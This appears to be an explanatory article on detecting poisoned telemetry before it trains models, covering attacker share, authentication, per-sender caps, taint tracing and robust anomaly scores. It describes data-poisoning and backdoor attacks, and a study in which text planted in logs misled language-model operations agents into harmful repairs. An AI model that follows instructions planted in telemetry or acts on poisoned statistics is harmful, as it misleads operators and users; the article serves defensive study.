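# Screening telemetry for poisoned data before it trains a model

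## How operational data become training data, and how they are poisoned

Telemetry is the set of records that a running system emits about itself or its use. It includes logs (written notes of single events), metrics (numbers sampled at intervals), traces (the route of one request through many programs), sensor readings, and user reports. Operators gather telemetry so that engineers can diagnose problems. Many also train machine-learning models on it, such as models that predict which machine will fail next, detectors that learn what ordinary network traffic looks like, and spam filters that learn from the messages people report. Because the systems keep changing, operators periodically retrain these models on recent records.

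Poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit organisation MITRE, uses a slightly broader definition that also includes removing samples and interfering with labels, user feedback or the collection process. Deleting a bad record does not change a model already trained on it, and according to the ATLAS entry, the effect of poisoning may persist in the model after the poisoned data have gone.

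Telemetry is exposed to poisoning in a way that a hand-built dataset is not, because the system records events as they happen and outsiders can cause those events. For example, a stranger can add a line to a web server's log by sending it one request.

Screening is the examination of records before training, in the hope of finding those that an attacker has placed or changed. The operator may then remove the suspect records, mask parts of them or give them less weight, and the name for all of this is sanitisation. (The same word, confusingly, also names the secure erasure of data, which has nothing to do with it.)

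### A fleet of 2,000 servers

Suppose an operator runs 2,000 servers that each send 500 records a week, or 1,000,000 in total. Every week the operator uses these records to retrain a model that predicts which servers are about to fail. If an attacker controls 40 of the servers, the attacker controls the source of 20,000 records a week, or 2% of the total.

The attacker's share, written ν (the Greek letter nu), is the fraction of training records that the attacker controls. It depends on the training window, meaning the span or number of recent records on which the operator retrains the model. In the fleet, a one-week window gives ν = 20,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.02, or 2%. If the window is ten weeks and the attacker seized the servers only last week, the same 20,000 records are among 10,000,000 and ν is 0.2%. It then rises to 2% over the next nine weeks if nobody notices.

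An attacker who writes a small share of all the records can also write a much larger share of the records about one group of servers. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 servers are of one hardware type, and that the attacker's 40 are all among them. The model learns about that hardware from 50,000 records a week, and the attacker writes 20,000 of them, or 40%.

Detectors also flag some genuine records. The usual measure of this error is the false alarm rate α, the fraction of genuine records flagged. If the other 1,960 servers send only genuine records, a detector with α = 1% flags 9,800 of their 980,000 records each week. That is about half as many records as the attacker sends in total, and some of the flagged records will be true reports of uncommon faults, which are essential for training a fault predictor.

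### The path of a record

When a disk in one of these servers fails to read a block of data, the record of that failure can reach the model.

Outsiders have some influence even over the event itself. They can send a server so much work that its load and temperature rise, which the metrics will correctly record, though they cannot make a healthy disk misread. They can also choose some of the words in a log. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a paper on investigating intrusions into cloud systems, points out that whoever writes or requests a stored object picks its key (its name), and that the provider properly copies the key into the log unchanged. The provider supplies other fields itself, so a single log line can contain text written by an outsider alongside values the outsider could not set.

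Next a small program on the server, the collector, turns the event into a record and sends it. Anyone who controls a server also controls its collector, so the attacker can use the 40 servers to report disk errors that never occurred or leave out errors that did. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a paper on AI agents that run computer networks, lists misleading logs, counters and protocol events among the things a compromised device may inject. Records can also change or vanish in transit. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing the events a client emitted with those the analytics system received, because a gap may point to loss or tampering. This comparison will not catch a false record from a captured server, because the record arrives exactly as it was sent.

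The record is then stored, perhaps for weeks. Only an insider, or an intruder who has obtained an insider's access rights, can alter it there. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends an append-only database with cryptographic signatures that records every lasting change to an item as a new entry with a note of what changed. The operator verifies the database's certificate at each training run and, if the check fails, aborts the training and audits the whole database. This protects well against the rewriting of stored records, but not against a false record that arrived by the ordinary route, because the database preserves it like any other.

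Append access is the ability to cause new records to appear but not to change existing ones. It is weaker than the ability to change records, but far more people have it.

A feature-extraction program usually turns raw records into numbers, such as disk errors per hour or the highest temperature of the day, before a model uses them. An attacker who can edit that program or its configuration can change the meaning of many records without editing the records themselves. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who redefines success from the web status code 200 (the request worked) to 404 (page not found). An attacker who can only append records can still influence the features indirectly, because some are summaries that a single false reading can change, such as a daily maximum.

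The model also needs labels, the right answers it learns from. In fault prediction, the label is typically whether the server failed in the following days, and it comes from repair tickets or from the server's own reports. If it comes from the server's reports, the attacker's 40 servers supply their own labels. Spam filters rely on users instead. *The War Against Spam*, a 2007 workshop paper by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Google's mail system counted spam and nonspam from each sending source, using automatic classification and users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". The system turned the counts into a reputation score and immediately labelled messages from sources with a very low score as spam. The component that learned new filtering rules also relied heavily on these clicks. Every account holder therefore had a little power over the labels, and Taylor and colleagues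 report that spammers opened accounts by the thousand, with the help of people who solved the CAPTCHAs.

Retraining is the last step. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, distinguishes three training arrangements by how much the organisation controls. An organisation may train a model from scratch on data it has collected, which leaves the data open to poisoning. It may fine-tune a model that somebody else trained, in which case that model may also have been poisoned. Or it may outsource the training to a firm, which can then alter the model as it likes, subject to whatever tests the customer runs afterwards. The operator of the 2,000 servers trains from scratch on its own machines, so an attacker without insider rights has to attack through the records. If the attack succeeds, the operator's own release process deploys the poisoned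 model. *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion*, an entry in MITRE D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defensive techniques, describes tainted models going into service "as routine updates".

### What the attacker can reach and know

Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attackers' capabilities into control over the training set, the model, or the source code, and query access, which is the ability to send inputs to the finished model and see its outputs. The attacker in the server example controls only a small part of the training set. This is the usual position of someone who poisons telemetry, and most of what follows concerns it. An insider who can edit the training code can bypass screening, and the usual remedies for that are permissions and audits.

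What an attacker knows about the target is separate from what they can access. Cinà and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the target, including the clean training data, the model and its parameters, and the training method. They concede that this does not always represent practical cases, but they consider it a useful worst case for testing a defence. A more realistic attacker gathers similar data, trains a substitute model on them, develops the attack against the substitute and hopes that it also works on the target. According to Cinà and colleagues, it often does, under mild conditions. The attacker can gather such data from the captured servers, which produce 20,000 genuine records a week before the attacker changes anything, a sample of what the model learns from.

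### What the attacker wants

One possible aim is to make a particular bad input pass as normal. For example, the owner of the 40 servers may plan tampering that raises the rate of disk errors and want next month's model to treat that rate as healthy. Cinà and colleagues call this a targeted attack. MITRE D3FEND describes the same attack on security monitoring, in which a detector learns to treat the attacker's behaviour as normal. It also notes the reverse, in which the detector learns to raise the alarm at harmless activity. The reverse attack can do damage too, if only because engineers stop responding to an alarm that is nearly always false.

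Another kind of attack, called indiscriminate, uses poisoned records to raise the model's error rate on all inputs until the operator stops trusting the model or switches it off. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, useless. They also demonstrated a focused version that stopped a victim from receiving specific messages. The result is old and concerns one filter, so the 1% figure can't be assumed to hold for a fault predictor. But it shows that even 1% or 2% of the training data can be enough to do damage, and the attacker in the server example controls twice the share that Nelson and colleagues assumed.

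In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds training records that pair a distinctive pattern, called a trigger, with a label the attacker chooses. The model learns a strong link between the two but behaves normally until an input contains the trigger. In clean-label variants, every poisoned record has a correct label, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack.

Some of these aims are easier to notice than others. General degradation shows up in any sound accuracy test, so an operator who watches the model's error rate will eventually see it. A targeted attack or a backdoor may leave average accuracy unchanged. This makes screening the data more important for those two aims, but also harder, because the poisoned records can resemble ordinary ones.

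### Attempts on record

The clearest published case comes from Gmail. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), a member of Google's anti-abuse effort, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to throw the filter off by reporting massive amounts of spam as not spam. He counted at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers needed only append access, which they got through a reporting button available to every user. Bursztein does not say whether any of the four attempts moved the classifier, so the case is evidence that attackers repeatedly try this, but not that it works. His first recommendation is to prevent a small group of users or addresses from accounting for a large fraction of the training data, which amounts to capping ν.

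In a second, less clear case, according to MITRE ATLAS, researchers at the security firm McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for payment). Somebody had submitted many samples of it within a short time to VirusTotal, a platform on which people share suspicious files. The samples had equivalent text strings, code that was between 74 and 98 per cent alike, and identical compile times. Someone had used a program to generate variants from one original. Some of the variants would not run, yet they still counted as members of the family.

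AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in another public database of AI failures, classifies the episode as "ingest poisoning" at the data preparation stage. The label is reasonable for the flood of files, but neither this record nor the ATLAS one names a model that learned anything wrong from them. ATLAS lists the actor as unknown and gives no motive. The unusual rise in reports alerted the researchers, who found the matching compile times only when they investigated. An attacker who submitted the same files more slowly might not have prompted an investigation.

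An earlier attack, on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, had a visible effect. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Its conversations could directly influence its replies, and a coordinated group of users sent it abusive language until it produced similar language for others. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. Chat messages are telemetry only in the broad sense that they are records of use, but they took the same route from the public, through the record, into the system's behaviour.

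### A scenario: the coding agent and the malicious library

Zhang and colleagues give a hypothetical example of telemetry tampering that is closer to current practice. A coding agent, an AI system that writes software, chooses Python libraries partly by using telemetry about which ones ran successfully. An adversary submits false reports that secure libraries failed and that a library containing malicious code succeeded. The malicious library then appears more reliable in the agent's statistics, and the agent recommends it to later users.

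None of the false reports needs to look strange, because libraries do fail and failure reports are among the most ordinary records such a system receives. The scenario also contains a feedback loop that Zhang and colleagues leave mostly implicit. If the malicious library does its advertised job as well as its hidden one, users who follow the recommendation will generate true reports of success. These reports reduce the attacker's share of the data but keep the recommendation going, so the harm continues. A screen introduced at that point would find little to remove.

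### Faults, wrong labels and drift

Much bad data is accidental. A faulty temperature sensor may stick at one value or read twenty degrees low, and a compromised server can produce the same low readings by subtracting twenty degrees from each one. Comparing signals that should agree can catch both problems. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* proposes a formal check that measures disagreement between metrics, traces and logs, and accepts the evidence as consistent only if the disagreement stays below a limit set beforehand on clean data. The paper warns that passing this check does not prove the data is correct, since correlated sensors may agree and still be wrong. For example, three thermometers on one faulty power supply can all be wrong together, as can three readings from one compromised machine.

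Labels also go wrong without an attacker. Taylor and colleagues describe how this happens in a mail system, where users mark only the filter's mistakes and many never mark anything. When a new kind of spam appears and fewer than half of its recipients report it, carelessly chosen training examples can include most of the new spam as legitimate mail. The filter then learns to let it through, much as it would after an attack.

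Drift is a genuine change over time in what the system produces. For example, new software shifts the normal rate of errors, customers change their habits, and hardware ages. The records are accurate, and a model that ignores them goes out of date. Spam also drifts, and Taylor and colleagues note that its source and content can change hourly in a dedicated campaign. A spammer who rewrites a message to get past the filter is an adversary but is not poisoning the data, because the new message is an accurate record of what spammers now send, and the filter needs to learn from it.

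*AI Data Security* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. This is a sensible first guess, but it can be wrong in both cases. A harmless software release can change the telemetry of all 2,000 servers overnight, and an attacker can spread the poisoning over many retraining rounds so that it resembles ageing hardware.

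A model learns the wrong thing as readily from a broken sensor as from a hostile one, but the operator's response depends on the cause. The operator replaces a broken sensor, corrects a wrong label, and retrains the model after drift. Poisoning, by contrast, means that someone has access they should not have or is misusing access that everyone has.

### Where screening stands among the defences

An operator can defend against poisoning by screening the data before training, using a robust training method, or inspecting the finished model. Robust training limits how far any bad records that get through screening can change the model. *AI Data Security* gives the example of an ensemble, in which several distinct models reach a consensus on each prediction, so that if poison has spoiled a few of them, the rest outvote them. For the finished model, Bursztein recommends running the new classifier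 beside the old one on the same traffic to estimate how much has changed, and keeping a "golden dataset" of curated attacks and normal content that every new version must classify accurately before it goes into production.

Each defence has a weakness that another partly covers. Robust training doesn't have to classify individual records, so it has no false alarms in the sense of α, but it depends on poisoned records staying a minority, which is hard to guarantee for the hardware type where the attacker writes 40% of the records. It also doesn't identify who sent the poisoned records. Screening flags particular records, which can be traced to particular servers or accounts, but it flags some genuine records by mistake. Inspection tests the model's behaviour, which is what finally matters, but only on the inputs that somebody thought to include. If the golden dataset holds ten thousand examples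 and none of them contains the attacker's trigger, a clean model and a model with a backdoor can get the same score on it.

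## Finding what outsiders can write, and checking records on arrival

Several useful checks need no estimate of what normal data look like. An operator can work out who can write each kind of record, confirm that a record came from the sender it names, refuse values that cannot occur, and limit how many records any one sender contributes. These checks discard few genuine records. They also limit the attacker's share ν, which heavily affects the statistical methods applied afterwards.

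### Listing the sources

The operator starts by listing every source of training records, who can cause a record to appear there, and which parts of it they can choose. For the fleet of 2,000 servers, part of the list might look like this:

| Source | Who can cause a record | What they can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Disk and temperature metrics | Whoever controls the server | Every value |
| Web request logs | Anyone on the internet | The address requested, the name their browser gives, the timing |
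| Repair tickets | Technicians | The fault code and the comments |
| Failure labels taken from servers' own reports | Whoever controls the server | The label |

The labels are easy to overlook because a program derives them instead of receiving them from outside. A list written from memory will also miss indirect routes. For example, a request to a public web page can cause an error in an internal service that outsiders can't reach directly, and the error message may repeat what the outsider typed. The surest way to find such routes is to test for them with the marker strings described later.

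### Confirming who sent a record

*PECR* (2026), a specification for ranking network vulnerabilities using telemetry, includes controls against telemetry poisoning. The sender signs each record with a secret key, and the receiving service uses the matching public key to verify that the record came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody changed it in transit. Each record also carries a signed sequence number, so the service can detect duplicates and gaps. A replay window, which sets a maximum age for records on arrival, stops an eavesdropper from resending old healthy readings.

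In the fleet, every server should have its own key. If all 2,000 shared one, a single captured server could send records in the name of any other. But the 40 captured servers each hold a genuine key, so their false records will pass all these tests. *PECR* acknowledges that authentication proves who the source is, not that its observations are true. It also bases its security analysis on the design, without attack experiments. Authentication does give the operator a fixed number of identities to reason about, and a way to find and remove everything a server sent once somebody discovers that it was captured.

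The receiving service has to set the source name on each record itself, using the key it has just verified. If it copies the name from a "hostname" field in the record, the sender can put any name there. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the same weakness in AI agents that read tool outputs. In a study it cites, an attacker who planted a single line of text could make a simple origin check miss most of the runs it had been catching. Matching each output to a call the system had issued, and ignoring any claim of origin inside the text, closed the gap.

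### Types, ranges and units

A schema specifies which fields a record contains and the type and unit of each value. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard, defines common schemas for telemetry. A companion tool called Weaver adds validation, according to *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026), a design for telemetry that AI agents can verify. Zhang and colleagues recommend looking for unexpected fields, wrong data types and overly long strings in the outputs of tools that agents call. The same tests suit telemetry.

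For a disk record, the schema might require a whole, non-negative number of read errors, a temperature in degrees Celsius between −20 and 120, and a timestamp that isn't in the future. The unit needs to be explicit, because a range test alone will miss some unit errors. If a server at a comfortable 35 °C reports in Fahrenheit, it sends 95, which is within the range but looks dangerously hot. Rules that connect fields are also useful. A daily maximum can't be lower than the daily mean, and a running count of errors can't fall unless the server has restarted.

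Validation removes broken records and clumsy forgeries. It also stops a single absurd reading from setting the daily maximum, which is the crudest way to distort a summary feature. It does not catch a compromised server that subtracts 20 °C from a true temperature of 55 °C, because 35 °C is a plausible reading.

### A cap on each sender

Suppose the attacker with 40 servers wants to raise ν from 2% to 20% by sending more records. The other 1,960 servers send 980,000 records a week. If the captured servers send x records between them, the attacker's share is

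ν = x / (980,000 + x),

which reaches 0.20 at x = 245,000. Each captured server then has to send 6,125 records a week instead of 500, about twelve times the usual number. If the training program simply takes whatever arrives, this works.

With a cap of 500 records per server per week, the 40 servers contribute at most 20,000 records and the share stays at 2%, however many they send. Real servers don't all send exactly 500, so a practical cap would have to be looser, perhaps 1,000. In general, if the attacker holds a fraction f of the senders and the cap is k times what an average sender produces, the most the attacker can reach is

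ν = kf / (kf + 1 − f).

With f = 0.02 and k = 2, this comes to 3.9%. The table also gives the attacker's share of the records about a single hardware type, which includes all 40 captured servers and 60 honest ones.

| Cap per server per week | Records from the 40 servers | Share of all records | Share for that hardware type |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (6,125 sent by each) | 245,000 | 20% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 3.9% | 57% |
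| 500 | 20,000 | 2% | 40% |

A cap can stop the attacker from gaining share by sending more records, but it can't reduce that share below the fraction of senders the attacker controls, which is 40 in 100 for this hardware type. The attacker can also concentrate a small allowance on one kind of record. If the honest servers produce 10,000 records a week that mention disk errors, and all 20,000 of the attacker's records mention them, the attacker has written two thirds of the records that teach the model about disk errors. So it makes sense to check each sender's share of particular outcomes as well as its share of the total. Zhang and colleagues also suggest this, giving the example of a single source that accounts for 90% of a tool's negative results.

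If the program keeps only a server's first 500 records of the week, it may discard the records of a failure, because a server in trouble often writes far more than usual. Taking a random sample from the server's whole week avoids this. So does keeping every record but weighting each one by 500/n when the server sends n records and n exceeds 500.

All of this relies on counting identities, so it is only as reliable as those identities. Suppose the cap is 500 and the attacker still wants 20%. If the program tells senders apart by a name written in the record, the attacker can invent 450 more names, for a total of 490 senders beside the 1,960 honest ones. If it uses keys that the operator issued, the attacker has to capture 360 more servers, for a total of 400 of the 2,000. Public user accounts are much easier to get than servers, and spammers have opened mail accounts by the thousand. For user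 reports, the operator should therefore also cap groups of accounts that share an address or some other feature that is hard to obtain in bulk.

### Events sent and events received

Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing what a client emitted with what arrived, which requires a reliable account of what the client emitted. One way to get that account is a hash chain. A hash is a short number computed from the contents of a record, and in practice any change to the contents changes the hash. In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the one before it. If somebody deletes record 312 in transit, the hash in record 313 won't match any record the operator has received.

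*Agent-Native Telemetry* combines such chains with verification on receipt and checkpoints kept outside the system, so that nobody can later rebuild the whole chain without being detected. It aims to let an operator prove that an event did not occur within a declared boundary of observation. In the fleet, the operator could show that a server reported no disk errors on Tuesday, rather than that its error reports were lost. This would not prove that the disks had no errors, because a captured server can leave every error out of a week of records and still build a valid chain over them.

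A server that stops sending leaves no gap between one record and the next, so detecting it takes a separate check. *PECR* specifies heartbeats, short messages sent at regular intervals, and an alert when a source falls behind its usual rate. Besides affecting diagnosis, missing honest senders raise the attacker's share of the data, because a cap limits only the number of records the attacker can send. If half of the honest records failed to arrive one week, the attacker's 20,000 would be among 510,000 in total, and ν would be 3.9% without any extra effort by the attacker at the captured servers.

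### Fields the system writes and fields a client supplies

Authentication and caps apply to whole records, but different people may determine different parts of a record. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* describes this division for records of access to files in cloud storage. The provider derives seven fields from the authenticated request: the time, the network address it came from, the access key, the account or role behind it, the storage area, the name of the operation and any error code. The client supplies the other two: the name of the stored object and the "user agent", a string in which a program identifies itself.

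The paper groups events into sessions using only fields from the first set, because an intruder could otherwise split one visit into many by changing the user agent with each request. A cap on senders needs the same precaution.

Outsiders have some influence over the fields that the provider derives, but they can't put their own text there. They choose when to make a request and which storage area to ask for, and they can cause an error code by asking for something they aren't allowed to access. A sensible default for training is to use the provider's fields as features and either drop the client's fields or reduce them to something bounded, such as the length of the string. This requires knowing which fields are which in every kind of record, and a large application writes hundreds of kinds.

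### Tracing outside text with a marker

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) presents AIOpsShield, a tool that finds client-supplied fields largely automatically. It protects AIOps agents, which are language-model agents that read telemetry to diagnose faults and then propose or carry out repairs. An outsider who gets text into the logs can lead such an agent to a harmful repair, such as reverting to an old version of a program with a known security hole. The outsider needs only append access, which they can get by making requests that fail in a way the application records.

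The defence works because an application writes a limited set of record types, which its owner can list in advance, and most of them have a regular structure. Before the agent goes into service, a crawler lists the application's public entry points, such as login forms and search boxes, and the owner adds any that it missed. A second program sends requests through each entry point with a harmless marker, the word CANARY, in the fields that a client can fill. AIOpsShield then searches the stored logs, metrics and traces for the marker, allowing for changes of case and for base64, a common way of encoding text. Outsiders can write to any part of the telemetry where the marker appears. Security engineers call this method taint analysis because it follows data from an untrusted source to where it ends up.

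The tool next derives a template for each affected entry. For loosely structured text, a language model writes a regular expression, a pattern that separates the fixed wording from the parts that vary, and labels each varying part. Real input may contain characters that the marker lacks, so the tool replaces the marker with five different random strings and requires one expression that matches all five versions. If the expression fails, the tool sends the model an error message and the model tries again. For strictly structured formats such as JSON, the tool derives the pattern without a model and uses the model only for the labels. Outsiders cannot influence this process because the data contains only the owner's requests. Pasquini and colleagues still advise checking the expressions manually, because they are not guaranteed to handle every possible input.

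When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield matches each entry against the templates and replaces the untrusted fields with placeholders. A given value always gets the same placeholder, even across sessions. The stored record keeps the original text, so engineers can still read what the client sent.

#### One log line

One of the test applications is SocialNet, a small social network built for benchmarks. During set-up, the tool asks it to unfollow a user called CANARY, who doesn't exist, and finds this entry in the log (shortened here):

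`[2025-Jun-01 08:51:02] ServiceException(errorCode=SE_THRIFT_HANDLER_ERROR, message=User: CANARY is not registered)`

The template divides the line into a timestamp, an exception type, an error code and a username. The marker appears only in the username, so the tool labels only that field as untrusted.

Now suppose that a real visitor tries to unfollow anna_k, who has closed her account. The log stores her name as usual, but the agent reads:

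`message=User: username#12 is not registered`

A second failed request about anna_k also produces username#12, and one about a different missing user produces username#13. The agent can therefore count the failures and see whether they concern one user or many. If a visitor enters a paragraph of false repair advice instead of a name, the whole paragraph is also replaced with a single placeholder.

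### How well AIOpsShield worked

Pasquini and colleagues first measured the attack without the defence. They used three applications (SocialNet, a shop and a hotel booking service), two agent designs, two language models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three kinds of harmful repair. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials. An attack counted as successful if the agent chose the repair the attacker wanted. Another language model judged this, and the researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes.

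About 90% of the attacks succeeded, with rates of 96% on GPT-4o (2024) and 84% on GPT-4.1 (2025). Because these models are not current, the results are weak evidence of how often the same text would fool a current agent. Among filters that look for hostile instructions, Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 missed every planted text, and DataSentinel, a research system, caught 15%.

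With AIOpsShield in place, none of the attacks succeeded. It used 84 templates for SocialNet, 132 for the shop and 12 for the hotel service, where outsiders' text reaches only the web addresses stored in traces. AIOpsShield replaces a username with a placeholder whether it is innocent or not, so the masking doesn't depend on recognising hostile text, which is a big advantage over the three filters.

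The zero is less impressive than it looks, though, because AIOpsShield finds entry points with the same crawler and request generator that carried out the attacks. The attacks therefore went through routes that the defence had already explored. The test shows that masking works on the fields it covers, but it doesn't measure how many fields the set-up missed that an independent attacker could find. Pasquini and colleagues argue, reasonably, that the defender has the advantage because the defender can read the source code and an outsider usually can't, but they don't measure that advantage.

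An appendix reports a test of whether masking makes the agent worse at its real job. With no attack under way, one agent using GPT-4.1 attempted 12 fault-handling tasks, three times each with AIOpsShield and three times each without it. It succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with AIOpsShield and 18 of 36 without. This is encouraging but weak evidence. The agent failed every attempt at five of the tasks, with or without masking, so those tasks couldn't have revealed any harm. The tasks also cover only two faults, a misconfigured port and a missing database user, and an engineer would hardly need text typed by visitors to diagnose either. A fault that only certain inputs trigger would be a harder test.

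### What taint tracing misses

The defence can miss entry points that the set-up never exercised. Finding them all may take a long search, because in some applications few requests leave a trace. During the attack trials, a hundred requests produced about 75 affected entries in SocialNet but only five or six in the shop, even though the shop needed the most templates. A new software release can also add log messages that no template covers, so the owner would have to repeat the set-up with each release. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that some telemetry may have no structure that a template can capture, in which case untrusted text could get through. The defence also does not protect against an attacker with more access, such as one who has tampered with the agent's tools or the software supply chain.

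The marker method also misses numbers that outsiders can change, because it finds only places where their text reappears. For example, a flood of requests raises a server's load, temperature and error counts without putting the word CANARY in any of them.

AIOpsShield protects an agent that reads telemetry, and Pasquini and colleagues did not test it on training data. It seems to extend naturally to models that learn from log text. The operator would apply the templates before training and keep the raw records, so the model would never see words that an outsider chose. Because the placeholders are consistent, the model could still learn that one user caused 300 failures. The method would help much less against poison in fields the model needs. In the scenario with the coding agent and the malicious library, the false reports contain only a library's name and the word "success" or "failure",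 so masking those would leave nothing to learn. In the fleet scenario, the attacker controls whole servers, so every field those servers send is untrusted.

### Checking that metrics, traces and logs agree

When an attacker can choose a value freely, the operator can still compare it with other measurements of the same thing. For metrics, traces and logs, the operator has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate. Suppose the three show 120, 121 and 117 failed requests, respectively, on one server in one hour. A simple measure of disagreement is the gap between the highest and lowest count divided by the highest, here 4/121, or 3.3%. If disagreement in clean weeks almost always stays below 5%, the operator might set the tolerance there. If an attacker who can only add log lines adds 60 false failures, the log count rises to 177 and the disagreement to 32%.

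An attacker's change goes unnoticed if it is small enough to stay within the tolerance. *CrossCheck* (2026), a system that validates the inputs of programs controlling wide-area networks, gives an idea of how small the tolerance can be. Those programs use traffic demand figures to plan routes, and CrossCheck tests whether the figures are consistent with the counters on the network's links. It detected 74% of the cases in which the demand was off by 2–3%, and all those in which it was off by 5% or more. It raised no false alarms when the researchers zeroed up to 30% of the counters, partly because the two ends of a link count the same traffic and rarely report the same wrong value by accident.

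These experiments simulated faults. An attacker can arrange for both ends to agree, which faults seldom do, and agreement is worth something only if the sources fail independently. Suppose that each of two sensors is wrong 1% of the time (p = 0.01). If their errors are independent, both are wrong together in p² = 0.01% of cases. If the errors have correlation ρ, the figure is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

which for ρ = 0.5 is about 0.5%, or fifty times as high. A shared clock can produce that sort of correlation without any attacker, and on a captured server one person writes all three signals. *PECR* notes a similar weakness in its own comparison of network paths, where someone who controls the system that holds the official policy can make the wrong views match.

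The operator therefore needs a second source that the attacker doesn't control. The device that distributes requests among the servers can count them independently, and a sensor in the rack can measure the temperature of the air leaving a server. The operator may have no second source for read errors inside a disk until a technician removes the disk and tests it.

Attackers can also exploit a consistency check. *PECR* describes an attack in which a valid source deliberately sends contradictory reports. Lowering confidence in the data is the right response to honest disagreement, but under this attack it creates more work than analysts can handle, and the specification leaves rate limits for each source to future work. The problem is worse if a training pipeline automatically discards every record on which two sources disagree, because anyone who can write to one of the sources can then get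 true records about an honest server deleted by contradicting them.

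## Scoring records for anomaly and setting the threshold

An operator who has no independent source to check a record against can compare it with other records. An anomaly score measures how unusual a record is, and the operator flags records that score above a threshold. Both the score and the threshold depend on an estimate of what is normal, which an attacker can influence if their records are in the data used to make it.

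### Masking, and the median as a remedy

Suppose a server takes these times, in milliseconds, to answer ten requests:

100, 101, 99, 102, 98, 100, 101, 99, 500, 500

A common rule flags any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean. Here the mean is 180 and the standard deviation is about 160, so each reading of 500 scores (500 − 180) / 160 = 2 and passes. The two slow readings have raised the mean and inflated the standard deviation. Statisticians call this masking. Larger outliers would pass too, because two readings of 5,000 would also score 2.

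The limit depends on the attacker's share. If a fraction ν of the readings sits at one distant value and the rest lie close together, the outliers can score no more than

√((1 − ν) / ν),

which is 2 for ν = 20% and 3 for ν = 10%. Above 10%, the three-deviation rule can't catch such a group however far out it lies. In the fleet of 2,000 servers, the attacker's 2% of all records could score up to 7 and would be easy to catch. Within the hardware type where the attacker writes 40% of the records, the limit is 1.2.

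The usual remedy is to replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the readings from their own median. The score is then

(x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD),

where the constant makes the scaled MAD match the standard deviation for bell-shaped data. The ten readings have a median of 100.5 and a MAD of 1.5, or about 2.2 after scaling, so 500 scores about 180. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, use a cutoff of 2.5 for this score. They also describe swamping, the opposite error, in which outliers distort the estimate so much that good readings look anomalous.

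The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of the data that someone has to replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far. Replacing one reading can do this to the mean, so its breakdown point is practically zero. The median and the MAD both have a breakdown point of about 50%, the highest possible, and the interquartile range has a breakdown point of 25%. If six of the ten readings were 500, the median would be 500 and the MAD would be zero. The score would then pass the six false readings and flag the four genuine ones, and an operator who deleted the flagged readings would keep only false data.

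False data can shift an estimate considerably even below its breakdown point. If 40% of the readings are false and higher than all the genuine ones, the median of all readings lies at the 83rd percentile of the genuine readings (0.5 / 0.6). Capping each sender's contribution is therefore useful even with median-based scores.

Even clean telemetry can cause trouble for these scores. If a disk reports no errors in most hours, its error count has a median and MAD of zero, so calculating the score would require dividing by zero. Metrics also vary with the time of day. Hochenbaum, Vallis and Kejariwal (2017), in *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning*, describe detectors that Twitter ran daily on its production metrics. They found that the three-deviation rule could catch large spikes but missed readings that were unusual only for the hour. So they split each series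 into a trend, a repeating pattern and a residual, and for metrics with many anomalies they applied the median and MAD to the residual. This method can flag a load at three in the morning that would be ordinary at noon.

### Scores for records with several measurements

The simplest score for a record with several measurements is its distance from the centre of the data, ‖x − μ‖, where x is the list of measurements and μ is the average record. This ignores how measurements move together. Suppose load and temperature have a correlation of 0.9. A server that is two standard deviations busier and two hotter than average is unremarkable, while one that is equally hot but two standard deviations less busy is very strange. Both lie 2.8 standard deviations from the centre. The Mahalanobis distance,

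√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

takes account of the correlation through Σ, the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of measurements varies together. It gives the busy server 2.1 and the idle one 8.9.

This score assumes that the data form one roughly elliptical cloud. If the fleet has hot-running and cool-running hardware, the records form two clouds, and a false record halfway between them scores lower than most genuine ones. If the data are labelled, the operator can measure each record's distance from the centre of its own class. A record labelled "failed" that looks like one from a healthy server then scores high, even though it is otherwise ordinary.

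Masking affects the Mahalanobis distance too. Rousseeuw and Hubert plot body weight against brain weight for 28 animal species, three of which are dinosaurs with large bodies and small brains. The dinosaurs stretch the ellipse so far toward themselves that they end up near its edge. The minimum covariance determinant, a robust alternative, estimates the centre and Σ from the most compact subset of a user-chosen size, and it identifies all three dinosaurs as outliers. It works best with more than five times as many records as measurements, and Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend other methods above about 20 measurements. They also point out that an outlier isn't necessarily an error, since the dinosaurs belong to a different population.

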